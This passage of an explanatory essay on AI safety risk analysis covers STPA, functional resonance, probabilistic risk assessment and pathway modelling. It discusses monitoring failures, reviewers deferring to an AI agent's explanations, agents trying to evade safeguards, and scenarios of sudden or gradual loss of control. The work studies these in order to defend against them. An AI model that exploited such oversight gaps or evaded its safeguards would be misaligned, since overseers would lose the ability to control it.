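The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. The same company policies govern the developers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. When staff are busy and tired of false alarms, they may loosen each safeguard a little, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The safeguards then weaken together from a shared cause, which invalidates any calculation that treats them as independent backups. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a sudden version, in which the company upgrades its model overnight and leaves the monitoring calibrated for the old one. In another pattern, reviewers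 read the agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

These problems are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and don't claim that any of them is happening at a particular company. They also acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different map and found different hazards. Functional resonance also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it isn't suited to an agent that is trying to evade its safeguards. A list of what an adversary needs is still useful in that case.

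Mylius also applied STPA to safeguards at an AI company and found organisational causes that less structured methods may miss, such as conflicting goals and security staff with too little authority. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide prompts that help an analyst connect the characteristics of AI with each part of a control loop. They emphasise that an AI may do exactly what its training taught it and still create a hazard. They covered only a simple arrangement and left systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later work, so their prompts don't yet address cases like the booksellers' spiral.

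Analysts have also begun to use language models for some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, used one to generate candidate scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards that an analyst looking only at the target system would miss, including a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a doctored description of the system that steers the analysis. Anyone using AI to search for hazards should therefore include the AI in the system they analyse.

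### Estimating risks that have no track record

STPA produces a list of dangerous scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the likelihood of each route to harm with its severity. Nuclear engineers adopted it after Three Mile Island, but it is harder to apply to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and cables, whereas nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also discover a way to fail that nobody anticipated.

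Their adaptation begins with a system's characteristics, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances. Assessors trace routes from these characteristics to harm in society, and work backwards from the harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of each route in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

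Broad probability ranges can be enough to show where more research would help. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of harm by one route between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and by another, independent route between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The yearly chance of harm by at least one of them is then between 1.1% and 10.9%. Finding that the less likely route's chance is exactly 1 in 1,000 would narrow that range only to 1.1–10.1%, whereas finding that the more likely route's chance is exactly 1 in 100 would narrow it to 1.1–2.0%.

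Carlucci and colleagues think even this is premature for loss of control, because no catastrophic case has ever happened, there is no agreed way to divide one into steps, and tests of AI propensities are immature. They preferred not to rank their hazards at all, because estimates from public documents would look more reliable than they are. Wisakanto and colleagues see broad bands as a way to reason openly about such uncertainty. Which approach is better probably depends on the decision. A utility with years of fault records can use numbers to decide between a tank and a second sensor. Numbers for an unprecedented catastrophe are more useful for exposing disagreements than for showing that a system is safe enough.

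An unwelcome estimate can also put people off the method. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and the answer was unacceptably low. This discouraged NASA from doing further quantitative risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

### Following a harm along its path

Pathway modelling is a simpler method that doesn't require probabilities. The analyst writes out the steps from a source of danger to an event and then to its consequences, and looks for places to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this for six risks and also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

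- intent: whether someone means to cause the harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do;
- entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both;
- polarity: whether one agent or several are involved;
- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback and cascades;
- reach: whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity;
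- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Treating intent as a dimension solves the checklist's main problem because the analyst records whether intent is present instead of assuming it. The paper classifies two of the six risks as intentional and three as unintentional. It leaves intent variable for the remaining risk, a sudden loss of control, because a very capable AI could carry out a disastrous plan whether or not it intended the disaster.

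The paths also show that the best place to intervene is sometimes after the beginning. In one, demand for AI leads to more data centres, which burn more fossil fuel and damage the climate. A developer can make training more efficient, and further along, an energy company can supply cleaner power. In the path to gradual loss of control, AI takes over people's jobs until they can no longer support themselves. The danger comes from useful, capable AI, which few people would want to remove, so most safeguards have to come later, such as making sure people's needs are met.

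Each path is only one example of how a risk could develop, and the ratings depend on judgement. The paper rates competency as "variable" in its discussion of gradual loss of control, but as "competent" in its summary table. That may be a slip, but it affects the choice of safeguards, because the paper recommends capability tests where the AI is competent and work on trustworthiness where it isn't.

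### Matching safeguards to routes

Once the routes are on paper, it is easier to see which safeguards affect which of them.

| Route | Suitable safeguards | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Access control, customer checks, detection of malicious use | The developer verifies anyone who wants advanced hacking functions, and the company cancels old logins |
| Accident | Testing, backups of a different kind, redress for people harmed | A pressure switch checks the AI controller, and the clinic has a number to call at night |
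| Interaction between AI systems | Limits on how strongly and how quickly systems can affect one another | Two towns' controllers can each draw only a fixed amount from a shared reservoir |
| Structural cause | Laws, common standards and agreements between competitors or states | Every bidder for the contract must keep the same minimum reserve |

Even the strictest customer checks do nothing about a misplaced sensor. A minimum reserve works because it applies to every bidder, so a careful company no longer loses the contract to a careless one.

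Redress is a safeguard even though it comes after somebody has suffered, because a quick appeal can stop an error from harming the next person. In Arkansas, an office that investigated complaints might have found the home-care algorithm's errors long before the lawsuit. In STPA's terms, an appeal supplies missing feedback. People need to be able to appeal without knowing how the software works, and someone needs the authority to correct the system as well as the individual decision.

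Limits on coupling need some coordination. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's brief halt helped, but many firms also paused trading separately, which made matters worse. A limit that is sensible for one system can be harmful when every system applies it at once, so whoever runs the shared market or reservoir is usually best placed to set it.

Some safeguards reduce the risk on one branch and increase it on another, as filtering the training data did. A complicated login may keep a saboteur out of the pump controls but delay the night operator by ten minutes in an emergency. An STPA analyst would have to consider that the operator might take over too late, and might recommend a physical switch inside a locked building.

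### The price of a wider search

These methods take much more time than filling in a list with four entries. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found everything older methods found and more, at lower cost, but they are promoting their own method. Mylius cites a more specific example from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google can easily spare two part-time engineers for five months, but a small hospital may not be able to, and the example concerns service failures rather than injuries. An AI developer may also change its model before a five-month analysis is finished.

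A small organisation can start with its worst loss and analyse only the instructions most likely to lead to it. It can also keep the four-part checklist for the misuse branch, which might take only an afternoon.

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the causes the analyst considers realistic, not every possible one. Suppose the water company overlooked a fourth, independent route with a 2% chance. The true risk would be 7.8%, not 5.9%, so a tree's total is only a lower bound even if every number in it is right. STPA's questions make omissions less likely, but they don't cover a loss that nobody listed or a controller that nobody put on the map. People from outside the company, such as the clinic's staff, may notice what its engineers missed.

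Incentives that affect a whole society are the hardest to include. In principle, STPA can cover them, since Leveson and Thomas count laws, insurance and culture as forms of control. Mylius notes that investigators have used a related method to examine the 2008 financial crisis, but they already knew which harm to explain. Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to the AI developer, because including society as well would have made it too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

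For the five firms that skip a safety test, an analyst could draw a larger map and discover that no regulator has the power to require the test. That would be a valuable finding, but the map wouldn't show how large a fine must be to make the firms run it. When the harm is a gradual loss of human influence, it isn't clear who could act as the controller, because governments may be under the same competitive pressure as the companies they are supposed to control.
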